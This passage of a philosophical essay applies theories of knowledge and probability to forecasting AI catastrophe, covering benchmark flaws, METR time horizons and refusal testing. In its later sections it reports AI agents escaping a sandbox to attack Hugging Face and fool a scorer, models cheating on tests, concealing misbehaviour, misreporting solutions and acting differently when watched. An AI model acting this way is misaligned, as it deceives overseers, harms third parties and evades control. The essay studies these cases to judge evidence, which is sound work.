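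Smith's theory is about justified belief and Williamson's is about knowledge, but a forecaster can use both. She can't check from her own position whether her belief is safe in Williamson's sense, but she can ask whether an error would call for an explanation. If it wouldn't, she can keep assigning the claim its probability instead of treating it as evidence. The question is worth asking about beliefs that rest on safety tests passed without a failure or on an extrapolated trend.

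### A hundred claims at 99%

Ana is organising a conference. A hundred speakers have accepted, and each has a 99% chance of turning up, independently of the others. They all turn up. Suppose Ana knew of each speaker that they would come, and deduced that all hundred would come. The chance of all hundred coming was 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Multi-premise closure implies that she did know it. According to this principle, someone who knows several premises, and competently deduces a conclusion from them while still knowing them, thereby knows the conclusion. *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* sets out the standard worry about the principle with twenty independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being false. The chance that all twenty are true is about 36%, so anyone who believes their conjunction and is right seems to be right by luck.

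The obvious responses are to deny that Ana knew the individual claims, which leads towards scepticism, or to give up multi-premise closure. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, rejects both and holds that in extreme cases people know truths that were objectively improbable. His reason is that safety has a different structure from probability. A claim is safe if it is true in every close possible world, meaning every way things could easily have gone. If each of the hundred speakers comes in every close world, then all of them come in every close world. The probability that they all come shrinks with each speaker added, from 0.99 for one to 0.9801 for two and about 0.37 for all hundred.

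In a simple model of this kind, people know every logical consequence of what they know. Williamson avoids this by adding a relation between formulas, which he calls epistemic counterparthood, so that what Ana can learn by deduction depends on how competent she is at logic.

Evidential probability can differ from chance. Before the conference, the chance that everybody would come was 0.37. But if Ana knew each of the hundred claims, they were all in K_S, and the evidential probability that everybody would come was 1. *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, by Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, describes a less controversial way to know an improbable truth. Suzy uses the name "Lucky" for whoever will win the lottery, and the winner will be John. She knows that Lucky will win, although John's chance of winning is one in a million. But her belief would have been true whoever won, because "Lucky" would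 have referred to the winner, whereas Ana's would have been false if a single speaker had missed a train.

Williamson's view looks worse if we consider all the ways the conference might have gone. Suppose Ana always knows the true claims, and any false claim keeps its probability of 0.99.

| Speakers who will not come | How often this happens | Evidential probability for Ana that everybody will come |
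|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.98 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.97 or less |

Over many such conferences, the evidential probability that everybody will come averages 0.99, although everybody comes only 37% of the time. The engineer who couldn't tell that her test had failed had the same problem, but here it can arise with each of a hundred speakers. A defender could answer that a 1% risk of absence is too high for Ana to know that any particular speaker will come. That seems the best reply for this example, and it doesn't rule out much everyday knowledge, since many everyday beliefs carry far smaller risks. If each speaker's risk of absence were one in a million, everybody would come to 99.99% of conferences, and the average evidential probability would almost match that frequency.

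Treating likely claims as known can greatly change an estimate of AI catastrophe. Suppose an analyst relies on a hundred safeguards, each with an independent 99% chance of holding for the next year. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% if all of them hold and at 5% if any fails. If she treats it as known that each will hold, her estimate is 0.1%. If she leaves each at 99%, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%, and her estimate is 0.37 × 0.1% + 0.63 × 5%, or about 3.2%. On Williamson's view, 0.1% is correct if she knows that each safeguard will hold. But she would need a very good reason to think she knows this, because the known chances support the higher figure.

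### Knowing a future that depends on chance

Making the individual risks smaller doesn't solve the problem if there are enough of them. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio begin with a person who has just dropped a marble and believes that it will land on the floor. On a natural reading of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that it will tunnel through the house and land on the ground underneath. Almost every claim about the future has some such chance of being false. If everything with a non-zero chance happened in some close world, almost no belief about the future would be safe, and people would know almost nothing about the future. A defender of safety must therefore say that the worlds where the marble tunnels are possible but not close.

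Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument is that this isn't enough. It uses the principle that whatever has a high chance of happening does happen in some close world. This is very plausible, since a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down. Suppose, for illustration, that each marble has a one-in-a-billion chance of tunnelling and that two billion people have just dropped one. Each believes that their marble will land on the floor, and in fact every marble will. The chance that at least one marble tunnels is about 86%, so by the principle there is a close world in which one does. In that world its owner's belief is false, so the owner's actual belief is unsafe and the owner doesn't know where the marble will land.

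Everyone who dropped a marble is in the same position, so it would be arbitrary to say that only this one person lacks knowledge. It would be just as strange to say that none of them knows, because whether Ana knows where her own marble will land would then depend on how many strangers are dropping marbles elsewhere. Giving up multi-premise closure doesn't help, since each person has only one belief and nobody deduces anything from several premises.

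Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider whether a defender of safety could allow knowledge when a belief is false in only a few close worlds. People could then know that a lottery ticket will lose, but multi-premise closure would fail. Some lucky guesses would also count as safe. In one of their examples, a match of a reliable brand would have failed to light by friction, but a burst of rare radiation lights it. The person who expected it to light was right, and would have been right in most close worlds, but she doesn't seem to have known that it would light.

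Alternatively, she could judge closeness separately for each person, so that other people's marbles don't count. Someone with beliefs about a huge number of marbles would still face the problem, unless we also judged closeness separately for each belief. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio regard that as a serious option, but it too would probably require giving up multi-premise closure, since a belief in a conjunction would have its own set of close worlds.

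The remaining option is to reject the principle about high chances. This is the option that fits Williamson's claim that safety is modal, not probabilistic, and it keeps both closure and knowledge of the future. The drawback is that an event can then have an 86% chance of happening without being something that could easily happen. *Quantum probabilities and the conjunction principle* (2012) tries to make the choice unnecessary by arguing that real quantum chances are too small to create the sceptical threat. If that is right, it resolves the marbles example but not the conference example, which does not involve quantum mechanics.

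Rejecting the principle makes "safe" a technical term. Ana might know that every speaker would come, and her belief might be safe in Williamson's sense, but she would still have been wise to arrange a reserve speaker, because she had a 63% chance of needing one.

Small risks of error add up over a long argument. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine that Suzy starts from something she knows and makes a million deductions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong unnoticed. The chance that she makes no mistakes is about 37%. If she makes none, and each correct deduction from what she knows gives her knowledge, she knows the final conclusion. John, who can't follow the reasoning but knows how unreliable such chains are, overhears the conclusion and believes it. He doesn't seem to know it, yet his belief is true in exactly the same close worlds as hers, so safety alone doesn't explain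 the difference between them.

*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* defends Suzy's side of this with another story. A rival has implanted a chip in the logician Beth's brain that has a 90% chance of ruining any deduction she attempts. One morning the chip fails to activate, and she reasons as well as ever. Intuitively, she knows her conclusion. The chip made it unlikely that she would reason correctly, but once she has done so, the conclusion is at least as likely to be true as her premise. Similarly, the chance that the author of a long argument about AI risk would slip somewhere is a reason for readers to check each step, but it doesn't by itself show that an author who made no slip lacks knowledge.

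### How induction adds to evidence

Jeffrey Dunn objected that, if E=K is true, the probability of a conclusion can jump from 0.9 to 1 when someone draws it. Williamson replied that the two probabilities hold at different times. This doesn't explain what entitles that person to the jump, or why Ana can't make a similar one from the odds on her ticket.

Williamson replies that knowledge depends on favourable circumstances as well as on the evidence someone reasons from. In his example, a person draws balls from an urn, putting each one back. After enough red draws, she can come to know that all the balls are red, provided, for instance, that she hasn't unknowingly drawn the same ball each time. Such circumstances make it possible for her to know the conclusion when she accepts it, but they don't raise its probability given the draws.

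An example shows that this is not a rule about probability. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, and either all ten are red or nine are red and one is black, with equal probability at the start. If there is a black ball, the probability of drawing red a hundred times in a row, with replacement, is 0.9^100, or about 27 in a million. After a hundred red draws, the probability that all ten are red is therefore about 0.99997. That is lower than the 0.999999 probability that Ana's ticket loses, but Williamson thinks that someone can know by sampling what the urn contains. If they do know that all ten are red, the probability rises to 1.

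Safety gives a reason to treat the cases differently. For the person with the urn to be wrong, someone would have had to put in a black ball, and she would have had to miss it a hundred times in a row. Ana would have been wrong about her ticket if the draw had simply picked another number. Beliefs based on sampling seem to have more trouble passing Smith's test, because a run of red draws from an urn with one black ball is a fluke and needs no further explanation. If so, that counts against his test, since much of science infers from samples.

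Some philosophers would say that the person must already have known the conditional "if I draw a hundred reds, all the balls are red", so her evidence made the conclusion certain as soon as she saw the draws. Williamson denies that she needed to know this beforehand. People recognise faces by cues too subtle for them to have imagined, so they couldn't have known in advance whose face would have them. He grants that Dunn has come very close to an excellent question about the fine structure of updating. Williamson explains why the probability can jump, but not how high it must be before it does.

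### Knowledge defined by probability

*Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2021) gives a probability threshold. On this account, what a person knows is also relative to a question, and the more probable an answer to that question is, the more normal it is. To find what someone believes, we rank the answers from most to least probable and add up their probabilities until the total reaches the threshold, and the person rules out the remaining answers.

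In their first example, someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The question is which toss will be the last, and the threshold for belief is 0.99. The first toss will be the last with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The probabilities of the first six answers add up to 63/64, about 0.984, which is below the threshold. Adding the seventh makes 127/128, about 0.992. The observer therefore believes that the coin will land heads within seven tosses.

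What she knows depends on what will actually happen. If the first toss is heads, which is the most normal outcome, she knows everything she believes. Goodman and Salow offer two definitions of knowledge. On the one that keeps Williamson's margin for error, if the first heads will come on the third toss, she knows only that it will come within nine tosses. Either way, she can know something about a random process that is still going on.

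Now suppose she sees the first toss land tails, which she had thought possible. With toss one ruled out, the same calculation gives tosses two to eight, so she no longer believes that the coin will stop within seven tosses. Goodman and Salow think this is the right result, although it breaks widely held rules of belief revision, under which discovering something compatible with one's beliefs shouldn't make one give any of them up.

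By the same method, whether Ana can know that her lottery ticket lost depends on the question. If the question is which ticket won, every answer is equally probable, and she can't rule out that hers did. If the question is simply whether her ticket lost, the answer that it did has a probability of 0.999999, and she knows it if it is true. Goodman and Salow recognise that it may be objectionable for knowledge to be this easy to get, and that one could deny that any context raises questions like the second. They also find a strange result when the question is who will win a lottery. Suppose a million people hold 1,000 tickets each, and Alice holds 999. On their simplest definition, an onlooker can know that Alice will lose, because she is slightly less likely to win than each of the others, but can't know this of anybody else. They prefer a stricter definition, which requires an outcome to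 be much less probable than another before anyone can rule it out on that basis.

This account also bears on the disagreement about 1,000 coin tosses, because what Ana can rule out depends on her question. If she asks which exact sequence came up, all heads is as probable as any other sequence, so she can't rule it out. If she asks how many heads there were, she can easily rule out 1,000, and at a threshold of 0.99 she believes there were roughly between 460 and 540.

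On Goodman and Salow's account, many small risks no longer add up to improbable knowledge. Suppose a hundred people each toss a coin until it lands heads. An observer who asks about one person can know that this person will finish within seven tosses. The probability that all hundred will do so is (127/128)^100, about 46%, but there need be no single question relative to which she knows all hundred claims. If she knows several claims relative to the same question, she also knows their conjunction relative to it, and everything she knows relative to that question has a high probability. But an answer to one question may tell her little about others. With ten people and a threshold of 0.95, someone who asks how long the whole experiment will last believes that it will end between the second and eighth rounds, but leaves open any total from 1 to 70 tails. Goodman and Salow regard how context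 fixes the question as an urgent problem.

They also use "evidence" more narrowly than Williamson does, to mean only part of a person's knowledge. In the coin example, her evidence consists of how the experiment works and which tosses she has seen. She can know that the coin will land heads within seven tosses without that being part of her evidence, and the evidential probability of that outcome stays at 127/128.

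If we apply E=K to the same knowledge, its probability is 1. Given that the first six tosses are tails, the probability of heads on the seventh is then also 1, although she knows that the chance is 1/2. Even on the first toss, the probability of heads is 64/127, slightly more than 1/2. *Giving your knowledge half a chance* calls such results uncomfortable for Williamson. He can point out that someone who actually saw six tails would no longer know that heads must come by the seventh toss. But before the first toss, a bet on heads on the seventh that counts only if the first six are tails would still look certain to win.

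The narrower usage avoids this, and it changes how a forecaster uses a conclusion drawn from statistics. If she knows that a certain failure won't happen, but her evidence in Goodman and Salow's sense gives it a probability of 1/128, then on their usage she still counts that 1/128 when she estimates the risk of a catastrophe the failure could cause. On E=K, the failure has probability 0 once she knows it won't happen, so it adds nothing to her estimate.

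## What can be known about present AI systems

A forecaster's p(doom) therefore depends on which claims about today's AI systems she knows and which she only has good reason to believe. Most of these claims are about events, test scores, what models cannot or will not do, or what goals they have.

How much a forecaster knows also depends on how strictly we use the word "know". Williamson requires that a person could not easily have been wrong, but doesn't settle how easy is too easy. On a generous reading, a forecaster knows a claim if it is true, she got it from a competent source, and nothing went wrong on the way. On a cautious reading, her source must also be of a kind that seldom goes wrong unnoticed. Newspapers seldom misprint football scores, so Ana knows the result of the match on both readings. Flaws in AI tests are much more common, so a forecaster who relies on a sound test may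 know what it found only on the generous reading.

### Events

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI confirmed this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside researchers from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the agents' transcripts and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

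Anyone who has read these accounts knows, on both readings, that the attack happened. The victim and OpenAI, the company responsible, agree that it did, the admission embarrassed OpenAI, and outsiders saw the records. The claim could be false only if all of them were wrong.

The event also shows that AI agents are able to do what they did. One documented success is enough to establish that a model can do something, but it may still be able to do something after any number of failures.

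### Test scores

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a bug, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes automated tests that the model has not seen. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then described an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

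The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody can fairly solve those 82, the highest fair score is 83.6%, and 80.9% is close to it. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some of the problems, which must therefore have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A score of 80.9% could therefore come from a model that solves nearly every fair problem or from one that has memorized many of the answers.

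Before the audit, someone who read "80.9%" knew that the model's fixes had passed the tests on 80.9% of the problems. She did not know that the model could fix about four in five bugs of this kind, even if that was true, because the score would have been the same if it were false.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks are broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If that is right, at least about 10 of the 80.3 percentage points must come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

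People who followed these scores arguably knew that AI models could fix many real bugs, which is true however we count the flawed problems. A more cautious view is that they knew little beyond the scores, since OpenAI had recommended two benchmarks and found serious defects in both. On either view, a forecaster should include the recorded score in her evidence and assign probabilities to claims about the ability it is supposed to measure.

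### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, records how often it succeeds, and fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, this is 1/2, so h is the time horizon. The number β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation penalized large values of β, which made every curve too flat. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. Its time horizon is 4 hours if β is 1, but about 4.7 hours if β is 0.9, because the flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

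Anyone who took the earlier figures as exact to the minute believed something false, but METR had published wide margins with them. In January, METR (2026) reported that the upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the others. A reader who concluded only that the best models could do some tasks that take people several hours did not have to revise that conclusion in March.

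Other reasonable choices can change the result more than the mistake did. With the corrected method, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is just under 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Pretending that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes lowers it to 9 hours, even though that is a better performance, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve and so raise the estimate.

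In another post from January, METR (2026) warned that the horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, and that many people overstate its precision. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to data on how OpenAI and Google use AI, the tasks AI succeeds at are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. If he is right, even an accurate horizon of 12 hours wouldn't show that a model can handle a typical 12-hour job in a research laboratory.

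For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR couldn't settle on a number at all. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) gave three results, depending on how one scores these attempts:

| How METR scores an attempt at cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
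|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. More data would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which scoring rule to use, because each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures how often the model passes by any means, which may interest someone worried about AI that ignores its instructions. But reading the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that a model could do 270 hours of work. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, so that choice isn't neutral.

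A forecaster can know what each scoring rule yields. She can also know claims that hold under every rule, such as that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete some tasks that take a skilled person several hours. But she shouldn't choose one of the three numbers and treat it as evidence.

### "It cannot do that"

In November 2026, METR tested models on open-ended work by asking them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new tests, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports this result. Readers can know from it that the models METR tested did not produce a useful evaluation with the instructions and tools they were given, but not that AI cannot design one.

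The broader claim could be false, because better instructions, many more attempts or a different judge might have led to a better result. METR staff also know their own field, so they may have set a higher standard than another organisation would. On the generous reading, someone could know that the models of November 2026 are poor at this kind of work. On either reading, she could not know that they cannot do it at all, or what next year's models will be able to do.

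Claims of this kind can go out of date very quickly. In November, an author who writes as peralice reported that models often don't stop cheating when it is obvious that someone is testing them. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days later. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line to the instructions, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the new model's cheating on one task from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the new result very tentative. The earlier observation may still be true of the models it was about, but a reader who took it as a fact about AI in general was wrong within a week.

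### The rule of three

Claims that a model will not do something usually rest on tests that it passed. For example, a laboratory might ask a model for help with a cyberattack in 300 independent trials. Even if the model refuses every time, it might still comply in some later trials, and the test does not show exactly how often.

Let p be the probability that the model complies in any one trial. The probability that it refuses n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, 300 refusals would happen about twice in 10 million attempts, so we can dismiss that rate. If p were 1%, they would happen about 4.9% of the time. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run has a probability of 5%:

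(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is 1% for 300 trials, and it would have been 0.6% for the 500 refusals in the forged test report if they had been genuine.

The bound doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being under 1%, because getting a probability requires a prior. Suppose an analyst initially thinks the model is equally likely to never comply or to comply with an average of one in every 1,000 requests. A model of the second kind would refuse all 300 test requests 74% of the time. After 300 refusals, her probability that the model never complies rises only from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.74), or about 57%.

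Even low rates of compliance with harmful requests matter when a model is used on a large scale. A model that complies once in every 1,000 such requests will comply about 1,000 times in a million. To bring the upper bound on this rate down to one in a million, a laboratory would need about three million trials in which the model never complied.

The claim that a model will not comply with the next request has a high probability, but it looks like a lottery proposition. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get 999 refusals and one answer. On Smith's test, that one answer might need no more explanation than a winning ticket. On the cautious reading, the analyst knows only that compliance is improbable.

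A defender of the generous reading can point to Williamson's urn, where someone comes to know by sampling that all the balls are red. The comparison helps only with failures common enough to show up in the sample. In an urn of ten balls, a single black one would almost certainly appear in 300 draws, but a failure that happens once in 1,000 requests probably wouldn't appear in 300 requests. The analyst could come to know by sampling that the model complies with fewer than one request in ten, but not that it never complies.

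She is better placed if she knows why the model refuses. Suppose a separate program blocks every message that contains a certain file, and engineers have checked how it works. If the file got through, there would have to be an explanation, such as a bug or a change to the program. On the generous reading, she may then know that the next such message will be blocked. Her belief no longer rests only on the 300 trials, which now serve as a check on the program.

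### When models recognise the test

The rule of three assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model recognised it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single training run. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

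In the worst case, a model always refuses when it recognises a test, so the trials it recognises give no evidence about what it does when it thinks a request is real. If the model recognises a share r of n trials, only n × (1 − r) of them count, and the upper bound becomes 3 / (n × (1 − r)).

| Share of 300 tests that the model recognises | Tests that still count | Upper bound on the failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test |
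|---|---|---|
| 2% | 294 | 1.0% |
| 20.6% | 238 | 1.3% |
| 83.7% | 49 | 6% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

A rise from 2% to 20.6% hardly affects the bound, but a rise to 83.7% would make it six times as high. The 83.7% comes from a newer study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting warnings" with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). These figures probably underestimate how often the models recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it in its reasoning.

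Hsu and Arnesen found, however, that all six models did better in real use than in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They suggest this happened because the models guessed what the test was for and often guessed wrong. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they concluded that the aim was to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they concluded that it was to resist malicious instructions hidden in their material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly and that they tested only six models.

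Together with the result for Fable 5.2, this makes a model's behaviour in tests harder to interpret than if recognising a test always made models look safer. In that case a forecaster could add a margin to her estimate of the failure rate, but as it is she doesn't know in which direction to correct the result. She still knows that the model refused 300 times. On the cautious reading, she doesn't know that its failure rate in real use is below 1%, and on the generous reading she knows it only if the tests happened to resemble real use closely enough.

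### "Cannot rule out" and "not reached"

Laboratories set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and other people often base their estimates on what the laboratories say about these thresholds. A developer that says "We cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold" is describing its own knowledge. The statement is true if the developer doesn't know that the model is below the threshold, whether the probability that it is above is 1% or 90%. "The model has not reached the threshold" is a claim about the model, and if people should assert only what they know, a developer that says this implies that it knows the model is below the threshold.

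A forecaster who reads "cannot rule out" learns that the developer lacks a certain piece of knowledge, and perhaps that the model isn't obviously harmless, since nobody bothers to say this about a model that is. She can't get the probability she needs from that phrase. She can learn from "not reached" that the model is below the threshold, but only if the developer knows it. Otherwise her evidence is only that the developer said so, and she has to estimate how often such statements are wrong.

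METR chose a third wording for GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that "we do not believe" the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The literal meaning is only that METR lacks these beliefs, though most readers will take it to mean that METR believes the opposite. On either reading, METR does not claim to know. That fits its evidence, since its own measurement had not worked and it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

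Outsiders often can't check the grounds for an estimate. In November 2026, after almost three months of work at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

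A reader can add to her evidence that METR reached this conclusion and that Cotra interprets it this way. She can't learn from METR what METR doesn't know, and METR calls its estimate very uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. On the generous reading, she may know that Anthropic's progress has sped up. She should assign a probability to whether it has sped up dramatically enough to cross the threshold, which depends partly on what "dramatic" means.

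### A model's goals

Many arguments about AI catastrophe depend on what future systems will want, and people often support them with claims about what present systems want. The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to establish even a limited claim of this kind. Many press accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. The agents were mistaken, since OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the answers.

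The evidence for this correction is unusually good. It consists of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that they sent each other. The reasoning, messages and actions are consistent with one another. On the generous reading, we know that the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked, but the cautious reading leaves more room for doubt. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and an agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its actions.

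Estimating p(doom) requires claims about a model's more lasting goals, such as the claim that it will follow human instructions even when it has the chance not to. Good behaviour is weaker evidence for such claims than it seems. A model with no harmful goals and a model that hides its harmful goals perfectly whenever someone might be watching would both produce a clean record. Since the record is equally probable on either hypothesis, conditionalising on it does not change the ratio of their probabilities. A clean record does count against the less worrying hypothesis that a model has harmful goals and hides them badly.

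For this reason METR found the misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but it did so fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious tendencies, such as seeking power. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

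Monitoring that catches clumsy concealment also gives some evidence about skilful concealment, because models probably don't go from clumsy to perfect concealment in one step. If some had started to hide serious goals, we should expect some partly successful attempts, and monitoring should catch a few. That makes the reassurance reasonable for now, even though successful concealment leaves no trace. But the reassurance rests on a probability, not on knowledge, and it weakens as models get better at recognising when they are being watched.

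peralice came close to making the mistake that METR fears. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the test environments, and for a while it seemed possible that Anthropic had solved the problem of models cheating for reward. A closer look at the records showed that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions, giving slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. Anyone who had already counted "Fable 5.2 doesn't cheat" as evidence would have had a falsehood among her starting points.

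There may be no single answer to whether a model follows rules when nobody is watching. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and their colleagues gave ten language models everyday dilemmas, with a rule telling them to set aside some value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. Averaged over 32 values, the gap between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. About a quarter of the variation came from particular pairings of model and value, so a model might follow one rule unobserved and drop another. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so some of this may be due to the wording.

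To know a model's goal from its behaviour, an evaluator would need situations in which the goals it might have lead to different actions. She would need to show that the model either doesn't recognise these situations as tests or acts the same when it does. She would also need to know what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of incidents to answer similar questions: whether agents took active steps to deceive people, whether they would have done worse things under other conditions, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

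Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could in principle avoid the problem of models that behave well because they are being observed. Researchers would have to identify an internal state that encodes a model's goal, and show that altering this state changes the model's behaviour in the way they would expect if it encoded that goal. They would also have to test the method on models with deliberately planted goals, to see how often it misses one. By the rule of three, a method that found all 30 planted goals in a test could still miss up to about 10% of such goals, and goals that arise by themselves in training may be harder to find.

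It is harder to establish that a model has no harmful goals than that it has a particular one, because a search that finds none may have missed one. Nobody currently has evidence that meets these standards for a leading model's lasting goals, so on either reading, nobody knows what those goals are. Optimists who take it as given that today's models are on our side include something in K_S that they do not know, and so do pessimists who take it as given that the models are only pretending.

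## What can be known about AI trends and expert forecasts

Most estimates of AI catastrophe depend more on the systems of 2028 or 2035 than on today's. Nobody can test those future systems yet, so forecasters extend past trends or rely on what experts expect. Both methods make it easy to treat something as known when it is only probable.

### Three speeds from one chart

If a time horizon of h0 doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

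h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

METR published three values of d in January 2026, each fitted to a different period. The table continues each trend for two years, starting from 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

| Models that the trend covers | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
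| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.7 | about 210 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | about 760 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | about 4,700 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 210 hours is about five weeks of work and 4,700 hours is more than two years. In November, Newsroom America reported a doubling time of four months, which implies about 1,000 hours.

The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks are used as well as which years. For models since 2023, METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and its newer set gave 131. Extrapolated over two years, these give time horizons of about 340 and 760 hours. Even for the newer tasks alone, METR's interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives time horizons from about 1,800 hours down to 370.

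The past is much easier to know. METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Even if we take the top of GPT-4's confidence interval and the bottom of Opus 4.5's, and reduce the Opus figure by a fifth to allow for the mistake METR corrected in March, the horizon grew about twentyfold. Someone who believes only that it grew at least tenfold has a wide margin for error, and she knows that it did on either reading of "know".

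The speed of past growth is also more certain than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating METR's human completion times as exact. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

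### A ceiling that has left no trace

Knowing that a trend held for years doesn't settle whether it will continue. Suppose that the horizon is following an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100 hours. If E is the horizon that unlimited growth would have produced, the horizon with the ceiling is

h = E / (1 + E/100)

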